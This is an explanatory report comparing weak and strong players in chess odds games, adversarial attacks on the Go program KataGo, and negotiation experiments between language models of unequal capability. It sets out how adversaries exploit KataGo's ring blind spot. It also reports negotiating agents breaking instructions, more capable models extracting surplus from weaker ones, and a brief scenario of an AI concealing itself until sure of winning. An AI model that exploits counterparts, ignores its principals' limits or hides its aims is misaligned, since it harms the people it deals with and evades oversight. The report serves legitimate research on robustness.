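The humans who beat Leela had to play extremely well. All of them scored at least 97% for accuracy on the website Lichess, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, while some players lost with 90–92%. The operators say the losses came mostly from deep tactical complications, which a master can usually handle with enough time, and seldom from obvious blunders. Five wins are too few to show that a win requires 97%, though, and accurate play is easier in a game that stays simple.

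Leela may have done better at rook odds than its performance rating of 2321 suggests, because 12 of its 17 opponents were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do. Leela also tended to allow early draws by repetition when the opening went badly. Weaker players took these draws and stronger ones played on, which helps explain why its performance rating was higher against titled players, at 2417.

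From these games and earlier ones, the operators estimate that a human needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with Leela at rook odds in classical (slow) chess, and about 2600 at knight odds. The knight-odds estimate rests on less evidence. Leela played only two knight-odds games in Jerusalem and won both. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin narrowly won an earlier classical match at knight odds, which is discussed in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

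Leela does far better at blitz than at classical chess. Against grandmasters in the world's top 50, with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, it won 39 games at rook odds, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. This puts the gap between its blitz and classical performance at about 600 Elo points, compared with a usual estimate of about 500. The comparison is rough, because the blitz opponents were rated about 550 points higher on average.

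Over a 60-move game, the blitz players had about five minutes each and the classical players about two hours. By the operators' estimates, this extra time mattered about three times as much as whether Leela was missing a rook rather than a knight. Part of Leela's apparent advantage in skill at blitz therefore comes from its speed.

Even elite players can misjudge how much a handicap will help them. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela at knight odds by 14 to 2. He expected to do much better at rook odds, but lost that match too, by 9.5 to 4.5.

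In early 2026 Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, managed it. He lost more games than he won on the first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14. Kaufman is sure that Leela's results would get noticeably worse with each extra minute on the clock.

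### Programs tuned to human error

In 2023 titotal ran a similar experiment and got a very different result. With a rating of about 1100, titotal should have had roughly one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish in an ordinary game. But with Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With both bishops missing, wins and losses were about even. With only a rook missing, titotal needed about 50 games to get a single win.

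The winning method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, the advantage grows to 50%, at 27 points against 18. Trades also leave the program with fewer pieces to set traps with.

Yet the operators of the Leela version trained for queen odds say a human needs to be close to international master strength to break even against it in blitz. More thinking time lowers that requirement. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* put an earlier version's performance at queen odds between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit, and the low end of that range is 900 points above titotal's rating.

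The main reason is probably that Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, and doesn't try to provoke human mistakes. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so it has little reason to prefer a confusing position to a simple one. A human who wants to trade pieces may therefore find it easy to do so.

Leela's developers first addressed this with a setting called Contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes how they then trained new networks on games at knight odds against a program that imitates strong human players. In the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, one of the people behind the bots says that networks trained for particular odds were much stronger than Contempt alone.

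The resulting style can look terrible. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best moves, even if this means giving away a couple of extra pawns. The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the style using rock-paper-scissors. In that game, as in matching pennies, a player has to give up some safety to win more from a weaker opponent.

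According to a reader's comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one of the specially trained networks played worse when it searched more than about 1,000 positions per move, until the developers added Contempt. The extra search found refutations to the network's best tricks, so it avoided them even when its human opponent would have missed the refutations.

So titotal's experiment understated how large a material deficit skill can overcome. The program it tested was superhuman at chess but did not use what people know about human weaknesses. Titotal's conclusion that some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill still seems right. Another reader, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela on the ninth attempt when it played without its knights and bishops. With so few pieces left, Leela had few possible moves in the endgame, so the reader could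 check each one for danger and Leela gained less from being better at search.

The online games far outnumber those in Jerusalem, and by December 2025 the bots had played over a million. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts a large set of these games by handicap, time limit and the human's rating, but its author suspects that the results overstate Leela's strength, perhaps because people who start winning often stop or switch to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Leela's quick play may also contribute, since its opponents tend to copy its pace. The author guesses that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. A reader adds that people may resign early, because the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch. The prize money and fixed rounds in Jerusalem avoided most of these problems.

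Some of the online results also depend heavily on a few people. At one of the largest handicaps, a single user who played more than a thousand games caused a spike in the results for players rated 1400–1499.

People also improve with practice against Leela, while the bot doesn't adjust to its opponent. One reader with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost the first few games at queen odds, gradually worked out how to play, and stopped after about 70 games with a score above 50%. Xiong said his earlier practice against the queen-odds bots had helped him. In Go, researchers have taken this kind of practice much further.

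### How weak players beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its "liberties", the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these studies, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses the network to examine future positions.

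Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries to beat the Go program KataGo. An adversary began by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo that did no search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger opponent. Each opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo, so it couldn't learn from its losses. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

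The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this protected version, and the second adversary found a deeper flaw. The adversary examined only 600 positions per move. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

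The second adversary is nonetheless a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Its 97.3% score against KataGo would imply an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's. But a single rating scale can't describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring. It first forms a small group inside KataGo's territory, strong enough to survive for a while. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of stones. The adversary then loosely surrounds the ring and starts to fill its liberties. KataGo could save the ring, usually by capturing the group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until about a move before it loses the ring.

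David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation for why it misjudges rings of stones in a reply to the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in layers, and in each layer information can travel only from one point to its neighbours. Wu suspects that the network learned to count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works if the chain of stones has ends, but in a ring the total can come back to where it started. The network then counts the same liberties again, so the ring looks safer than it is.

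When Wu edited such positions to break the ring while changing little else, KataGo evaluated them correctly. He thinks large rings of this kind occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo had little chance to learn a better method during training. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

People can use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more top Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

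### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the problem. Wu had already begun the first. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games with positions that contained rings, and he later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new versions.

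For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the current adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. For the third, which tested Wu's explanation, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly, and trained it to about the level of the best humans.

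They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the win rates, with the undefended KataGo for comparison.

| Defence | Positions the program examined per move | Adversary's wins | Computation used to train the adversary, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (2022)** | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| **None (2022)** | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| **Practice from ring positions (May 2024)** | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
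| **Practice from ring positions (May 2024)** | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| **Nine-round arms race** | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| **Nine-round arms race** | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks high mainly because the transformer had a short training run, while its adversary was adapted from the original adversary, which had already been trained for a long time. The adaptation itself took less computation than training the transformer.

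All the adversaries in the table used some form of ring. The differences between these rings look slight to a human, and amateurs can defend against each of them almost every time. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had seen but not slightly different ones. Since the transformer has the same weakness, the convolutional network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training is the cause, because a program that only meets opponents like itself may never have to deal with such positions.

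Another adversary, which didn't use rings, set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, still a superhuman level, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

The defences made KataGo somewhat harder to trick. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the arms-race version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The training also seems to have made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, since the original, undefended version beat the arms-race version in 66% of their games.

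A hybrid of the two network types may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a convolutional network and a hybrid one on the same million human games. Each network then played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from positions where the adversary had already set up a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of these games and the hybrid in 24%. This is a clear improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid. Wu's practice positions had also worked well against the old adversary, but its win rate recovered to 47% after Wang and colleagues retrained it.

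### Average-case and worst-case strength

The chess and Go results are consistent with each other once we distinguish average-case strength from worst-case strength. Average-case strength, which Elo ratings measure, is how well a player does against the opponents and positions it normally faces. Worst-case strength is how well it does against an opponent chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

A program's average-case and worst-case performance can differ greatly. Suppose a program has a flaw that loses it one game in a thousand against ordinary opponents. Fixing the flaw would improve its results by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is hard to notice in a rating and provides little signal for self-play training. But an opponent that can bring about the fatal position in 97 games out of 100 will win those 97. Average-case strength still helps to some extent, since KataGo lost less often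 when it searched more, but it doesn't remove the weakness.

In both games, the players that beat expectations had trained against their opponents or close imitations of them. Leela's odds networks, which were stronger than their human opponents, trained against a program that imitates people. The Go adversaries, which were weaker than KataGo overall, trained against KataGo itself. Knowledge of a particular opponent is therefore an advantage separate from general skill, and either the stronger or the weaker side may have it.

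The Go adversaries also had a fixed target. KataGo couldn't change its play during the attack, much like the machine in Gilboa and Samet's theorem, which the unlimited player learns to predict. A person who lost the same way several times would probably start to avoid rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs could likewise keep learning during an attack.

Defending KataGo against a known attack takes relatively little computation. In the nine-round arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The adversaries still finished ahead because the defender's training stopped first, and the last adversary could then train against its final version. With another round of training, KataGo would probably have beaten that adversary too, though not the next one.

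The adversary's other advantage was that it could lose many games in training and use up only computing time. Its training took the equivalent of about six years on a single graphics processor. An attacker in a real conflict may get only one attempt, and a failed attempt warns the target. But attackers can sometimes practise on a copy of the target. Anyone can download KataGo, and the weakness people found in it also existed in programs they couldn't download. If an AI system's model is public, or a rival has stolen it, opponents can practise against it in the same way.

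The Go results show that a weak player can beat a much stronger one after somebody has found a suitable weakness, but not that weaker agents could find one in a superhuman opponent without help. The adversary plays Go badly, but a skilled research team with a lot of computing power found the flaw it exploits. The objection that the results don't really show the weak beating the strong is therefore partly right.

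### What the board leaves out

In all these games, both players can see the whole board, including any handicap. In his essay on the Stockfish games, titotal notes that real conflicts also involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, which all favour the more intelligent side. But an AI system that humans caught early might face a handicap much worse than a missing queen, with all the world's militaries against it while it still depended on people for electricity. A reader replied that such a system wouldn't reveal itself until it was sure of winning. Chess games can't test that claim, because a chess program can't hide from its opponent that a game has started.

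The results also don't show what would be equivalent to a rook in a conflict over money or computing power. In chess the players can't buy more pieces, bring in allies or refuse to play. Some of the most effective measures in the Go research came from outside the game, such as the rule about passing that completely stopped the first adversary. If a system survives its first loss and someone can correct it between games, it is harder to exploit than its record in any one game suggests.

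Chess and Go are also zero-sum, so the players have nothing to bargain over. The closest thing to a deal is a draw, which Leela often allowed when the opening had gone badly. But a draw only splits the point that one player would otherwise have won, and no agreement could increase the total.

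## Bargaining experiments with language models of unequal strength

Both sides can gain from a negotiation. If a buyer would pay up to $60 for a bicycle and its owner would accept $40, a sale creates a surplus of $20, and the price determines how they split it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now negotiate on people's behalf, and several teams have matched stronger models against weaker ones. Among models from the same developer, the more capable one usually gets the larger share. The pattern is much less regular among models from different developers, and an agent's role and instructions can matter more than how capable it is.

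### A week of trading at Anthropic

The most realistic test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, copies of the company's model Claude bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat channel without consulting anyone.

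Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants didn't learn about this until after a final survey. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to actual exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

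The same people offered the same items in every market, so Anthropic could compare what each item sold for with different agents. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

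Adding the two price effects together gives the following prices, compared with a deal between two Haiku agents:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku sells** | no change | −$2.45 |
| **Opus sells** | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

If both sides upgrade to Opus, the price barely changes, but each side does better by upgrading whatever the other does. If Opus cost each side $1 more per deal, both would pay for it and end up about $1 worse off, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The extra deals might make up for this if those sales would not otherwise have happened. But Opus agents may just have reached the best bargains first, which, as Anthropic points out, could also make the price advantage look bigger than it is.

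People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 respondents who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for statistical significance, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference. The fairness averages could also hide bad deals. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's bad sales and bad purchases would have pulled its average in opposite directions. On the other hand, participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered, so they had a better chance of spotting a bad deal than ordinary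 customers would.

The participants were also volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money they had been given. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want his co-workers to see him as a haggler. Firms trying to get the most out of strangers might use a stronger model quite differently.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Items from sellers who asked for this sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from higher asking prices. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The comparison isn't quite even, because Anthropic assigned the models at random while people chose their own instructions, and people who like to haggle may own different things. In an earlier test, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), models that pretended to be desperate or acted aggressively won substantially more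 often.

### Haggling over cars and houses

A year earlier, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had compared a wider range of models in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models haggled over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall, and the much older GPT-3.5 did worst as both buyer and seller.

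Those two models differ in age, size and training, so we can learn little from comparing them about which difference mattered. A second tournament used six versions of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. This is stronger evidence that capability itself helps, because versions of one model have much more in common than the first two models do.

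The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. But skill may have mattered more for the seller because of this particular set-up, in which the buyer always made the first offer and only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

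A good price per sale doesn't guarantee a high total profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate of any seller but closed few deals, whereas GPT-4.1 balanced profit rate with number of deals and earned over 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. Some agents broke their instructions by spending more than the buyer's budget or selling below cost. They did worse than the minimum they could have guaranteed themselves by refusing to trade.

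### A bigger total and a bigger share of it

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three games in which a better agreement can benefit everyone, unlike haggling over a price, where one side's gain is the other's loss unless the deal falls through. In one game, agents divide items that they value differently. In another they negotiate the terms of a treaty, and in the third they decide which shared projects to fund and who will pay. The experiment covered more than 5,000 games, with more than 30 models and groups of up to ten agents. It measured a model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

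Deciding whether an agent has taken too much requires a standard of fairness. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), compares each agent's payoff in the first two games with the Nash bargaining solution described earlier. For shared projects it uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party pays in proportion to its benefit. If a park costs 45 and is worth 60 to one party and 30 to another, their fair contributions are 30 and 15. If the first party persuades the second to pay 25, the first gains 10 more than is fair.

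Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents increased the total payoff and also took more from weaker ones. Play turned from fair to exploitative at a level of capability that the leading models of the time had already reached.

An invented example with three items shows how the two can go together.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Book** | 6 | 1 |
| **Lamp** | 3 | 3 |
| **Chair** | 1 | 6 |

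Two clumsy agents might toss a coin for each item, which gives each 5 on average. A more capable A could work out what B values and propose to take the book and the lamp, leaving B the chair. The total rises from 10 to 15, of which A gets 9 and B gets 6. B does better than with the coin tosses but worse than under the Nash solution, in which each agent gets its favourite item and they toss a coin only for the lamp, averaging 7.5 each.

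The knowledge A uses to find the better trade also lets it work out how much B would pay. If A charged B 2 for the chair, B would be left with 4. That is less than B would have got from a clumsy partner, but B might still accept if the alternative were nothing. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

Letting a model reason longer before answering did not reliably improve its deals. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that a more capable model sometimes did worse than a less capable one when the agents' interests conflicted strongly.

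The findings differ on which kinds of negotiation protect the weaker side. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating accords, while the later study found that treaty bargaining was more robust to capability gaps than the other two games. The ranking of the games may therefore depend on the choice of models and settings.

The thesis also includes preliminary results for games with more than two parties. In these games, the more capable agents sometimes kept or even increased their advantage, partly through the coalitions that formed, although weaker parties could in principle combine against the strongest.

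This evidence is weakest in how it measures capability. LMArena ratings reflect which answers people like. Highly rated models also tend to be newer and to come from different companies than lower-rated ones, so their training may have taught them to bargain differently for reasons unrelated to capability.

### Models that favour buyers

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes goods for 30 per unit and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds.

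Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better in both roles. The smaller GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini.

The three companies' top models are harder to rank. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing. One entry (59%) is calculated from the others and the published averages.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
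|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro sells** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Against every opponent, Qwen gets a larger share than the other models do when it buys and a smaller share when it sells. GPT-5.2 shows nearly the opposite pattern. Qwen seems to settle on terms that suit the buyer whichever side it represents, and when it trades with itself the buyer gets almost everything. A company that chose Qwen for its results as a buyer could lose a lot of money by using it as a seller.

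A ranking reappears if we average each model's share over both roles. Gemini then gets 56% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen, and GPT-5.2 gets 54% against Qwen. These gaps are fairly small compared with the effect of which role a model plays.

Liang and Xu conclude that which company made a model can matter more than how capable it is, since Qwen's top model is highly capable but the weakest seller. However, they rank models only within each company's range, and the three companies' top models may not be equally capable, so a capability gap may explain part of Qwen's deficit. They also can't say what in the training produced these differences. To find out, someone would have to train the same base model in several ways and have the resulting models bargain with each other.

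Capability mattered much more for avoiding bad mistakes. The companies' weakest models agreed to loss-making contracts in 19% of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the top tier never did. Nearly all of these contracts involved two older models that don't reason before answering. A simple program that checks each contract for a loss would catch such mistakes. A company with a weak model could use one to protect its guaranteed minimum, but it would still have no way to get a better share.

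### What patience is worth

The most powerful influence on the split was neither the model nor its maker but how patient the agents were supposed to be. The economist Ariel Rubinstein explained why patience helps in a model from 1982. Two players take turns to propose a split, and a deal one round later is worth only δ times as much to a player. If δ₁ belongs to the player who proposes first and δ₂ to the other, the first gets a share of

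(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If the first player's δ is 0.9 and the second's is 0.4, the first gets 94%, but it gets only 16% if we swap the two values. An impatient player loses so much by waiting that it does better to accept a small share now.

Liang and Xu told both agents each other's δ. Theory predicts that the buyer in their game will get about 91% with the first pair of values, when it is the patient side, and 13% when it is the impatient one. When the models played copies of themselves, the buyers got 71% and 40%. Patience therefore helped, but the agents stayed much closer to an even split than theory predicts.

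The experiment's main factors explain only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation and the model's tier for 8%. The low figure for tier is weak evidence that capability hardly affects who gets what, partly because the factors explain so little of the variation. More importantly, the calculation uses games in which both agents were the same model, so neither side had a capability advantage to exploit.

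The games between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini are a better test. In these games, changing which side was patient moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 for changing which side had the stronger model. Patience still mattered more, but the size of its effect depends on how extreme the chosen values of δ are. A player with a δ of 0.4 loses 60% of a deal's value in every round, which few real negotiators do.

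Patience and capability are also hard to separate. GPT-5.2 earned more than GPT-5-mini as a seller partly by holding out for longer. It may have calculated that waiting would earn it more, or its training may simply have made it slower to concede. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made it reach agreement faster but didn't change how the two sides shared the surplus.

Two language models can exchange offers within seconds, so their users may lose almost nothing by waiting another round. Liang and Xu therefore suggest that users set their agent's patience independently of how much they would actually lose by waiting. This resembles the union negotiator's vow to resign. But in the experiment both agents knew the other's δ for certain, whereas a real counterpart would have to decide whether to believe a claim of endless patience. If both users chose extreme patience, neither would gain an advantage,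 and the talks could drag on.

### Knowing the other side's wishes without using them

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a capable negotiator can benefit from knowing what the other side wants. Two agents, both using Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, negotiated a car sale with ten terms to settle, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

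Giving a list only to the seller hurt the seller and helped the buyer. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, the seller's average fell from 0.446 when neither side had a list to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%. Buyers with a list gained only 0.016.

The sellers usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly in the reasoning they wrote before each offer. But they then conceded on them without asking for much in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was almost the same as when the buyer gave way on these features. Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring each agent to name something it wanted in return for every concession. This made individual offers look more sensible, but the final deals were no more efficient, and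 informed agents more often failed to agree.

The first price either side mentioned was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in other models. When each model bargained with itself, the correlation between the opening offer and the final price was about 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Opening offers also clustered on a few round numbers, such as 50, even when the seller's costs differed. If a model starts from its usual number and moves little from it, longer reasoning may not change the result much, which could be why Zhang and colleagues found that it helped so little.

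Anyone who knows about these habits could exploit them without being a better bargainer overall, as the Go adversaries exploited KataGo's blind spot. Cosentino and colleagues' main results come from one model, though they repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The habits may also disappear if developers train agents on whole negotiations, so that they learn to ask for something in return.

Ríos and colleagues also show that general test scores are a poor guide to bargaining ability. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general tests, but the smaller model negotiated much worse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller of the six models tested but a poor buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get more than its opponents in both roles.

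### Small models in simple games

Stronger models have little to gain in some games. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten freely downloadable models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, against each other in five classic games. The correlation between a model's size and its payoff was only 0.37, so size accounted for about 14% of the variation in payoff.

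One of the smallest models, Granite4.1 3B, had the best results in two of the games. The first was a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. No strategy in such an auction beats bidding exactly what the item is worth to you. Granite always did this, so a larger model could do no better. The second was Chicken, where Granite always swerved. A larger version, with 8 billion parameters, drove straight in 96% of its games and did much worse, presumably because it crashed so often.

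The other games gave mixed results. In Colonel Blotto, a zero-sum game in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields, all ten models scored between 48 and 51 out of 100. In a market game where two firms choose how much to produce, scores ranged from 8 to 49, and the largest model came first.

None of these games involved haggling. The models played single rounds with no record of earlier ones, so they couldn't study an opponent and adapt, as a stronger player can in a repeated game. Size is also only a rough measure of capability, because a recent small model can be better than an older large one. Mammadli and colleagues show that a small model can be good enough for a simple game, but we can infer little from this about how it would do in a long negotiation.

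### A model that nobody uses

A party can also gain by changing which models are available. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes how a party can benefit from releasing a new model even if nobody uses it.

In their example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them over how to divide a sum worth 1. A regulator who wants the split to be as equal as possible sets the rules, such as whether the agents may exchange messages and whether each knows how patient the other is. At first there are four models to choose from, and the fairest rules allow messages but keep each agent's patience secret. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can use too.

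| | Alice gets | Bob gets | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| **After the release, under the old rules** | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| **After the release, under new rules** | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model and Bob would lose a lot. To prevent this, the regulator bans messages and makes each side's patience public. Under the new rules, both players do better with one of the original models, so neither uses the new one. But Alice is now better off than before the release, and Bob is worse off.

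For this, Alice needs only the ability to add an option that will change what the regulator does. She doesn't need a better model than Bob, since both can use the same ones. She would gain from the release even if the rules stayed the same, so she isn't bluffing, and the regulator can't discourage her by promising not to react. It would have to keep the new model out of the market or find rules that work well with it.

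Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 such situations. Adding a model often helped one player and hurt the other, and in about a third of those cases neither player used the new model. This shows that the conditions for the trick are fairly common, but not that anyone would spot the opportunity, since the simulations only added models and recorded what changed.

The payoffs are also statistical estimates, based on earlier games between 13 models that are now old. The published formula adds one number for the rules to another for the pair of models. Taken literally, this means a change in the rules would raise or lower the payoffs of all a player's options equally, so each player's best choice of model would stay the same. But in the example, Alice and Bob change models when the rules change, so it must rest on a more detailed calculation than the one described.

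A failed negotiation gets a perfect fairness score because both sides get nothing, so a regulator that cares only about this score might choose rules that prevent agreement. In the simulations, new models often made outcomes worse when the regulator tried to maximise fairness, but often improved them when it tried to maximise the total payoff.

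## Language models in social dilemmas and simulated crises

In the bargaining experiments, the more capable of two models from the same developer usually got the larger share. This doesn't settle whether more capable models are better at avoiding outcomes that hurt everyone, such as mutual defection or war. Capability could help an agent see where its choices lead, but it could also make cooperation less likely, because an agent that correctly analyses a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma will find that defecting pays. Experiments with language models show signs of both effects, and no general tendency for more capable models to cooperate more.

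### Fifteen hundred dilemmas

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes choices. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list of about 1,600 risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out the 604 in which several parties' choices affect each other, matched each to one or more of six standard games, and wrote a story for each match. It then graded the stories, and the researchers discarded those that were unrealistic or didn't fit the game.

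In one story, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead, while a rival state faces the same choice. The minister's country does best if it alone presses ahead and worst if it alone accepts limits, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended pressing ahead.

Each model read every story twice, once from each side, and chose an action each time without knowing its choice from the other side. Cobben and colleagues counted the two actions as a success if together they gave the highest total payoff. The models succeeded 61% of the time on average. The table shows some of the models, and its last column covers all six games.

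| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coordination | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 92% | 70% | 91% | 87% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84% | 87% | 84% | 78% | 81% |
| **GPT-4o** | 79% | 88% | 72% | 66% | 76% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 77% | 71% | 79% | 73% | 72% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 91% | 31% | 81% | 63% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 91% | 85% | 89% | 63% |
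| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 9% | 79% | 31% | 92% | 46% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 54% | 20% | 88% | 35% |
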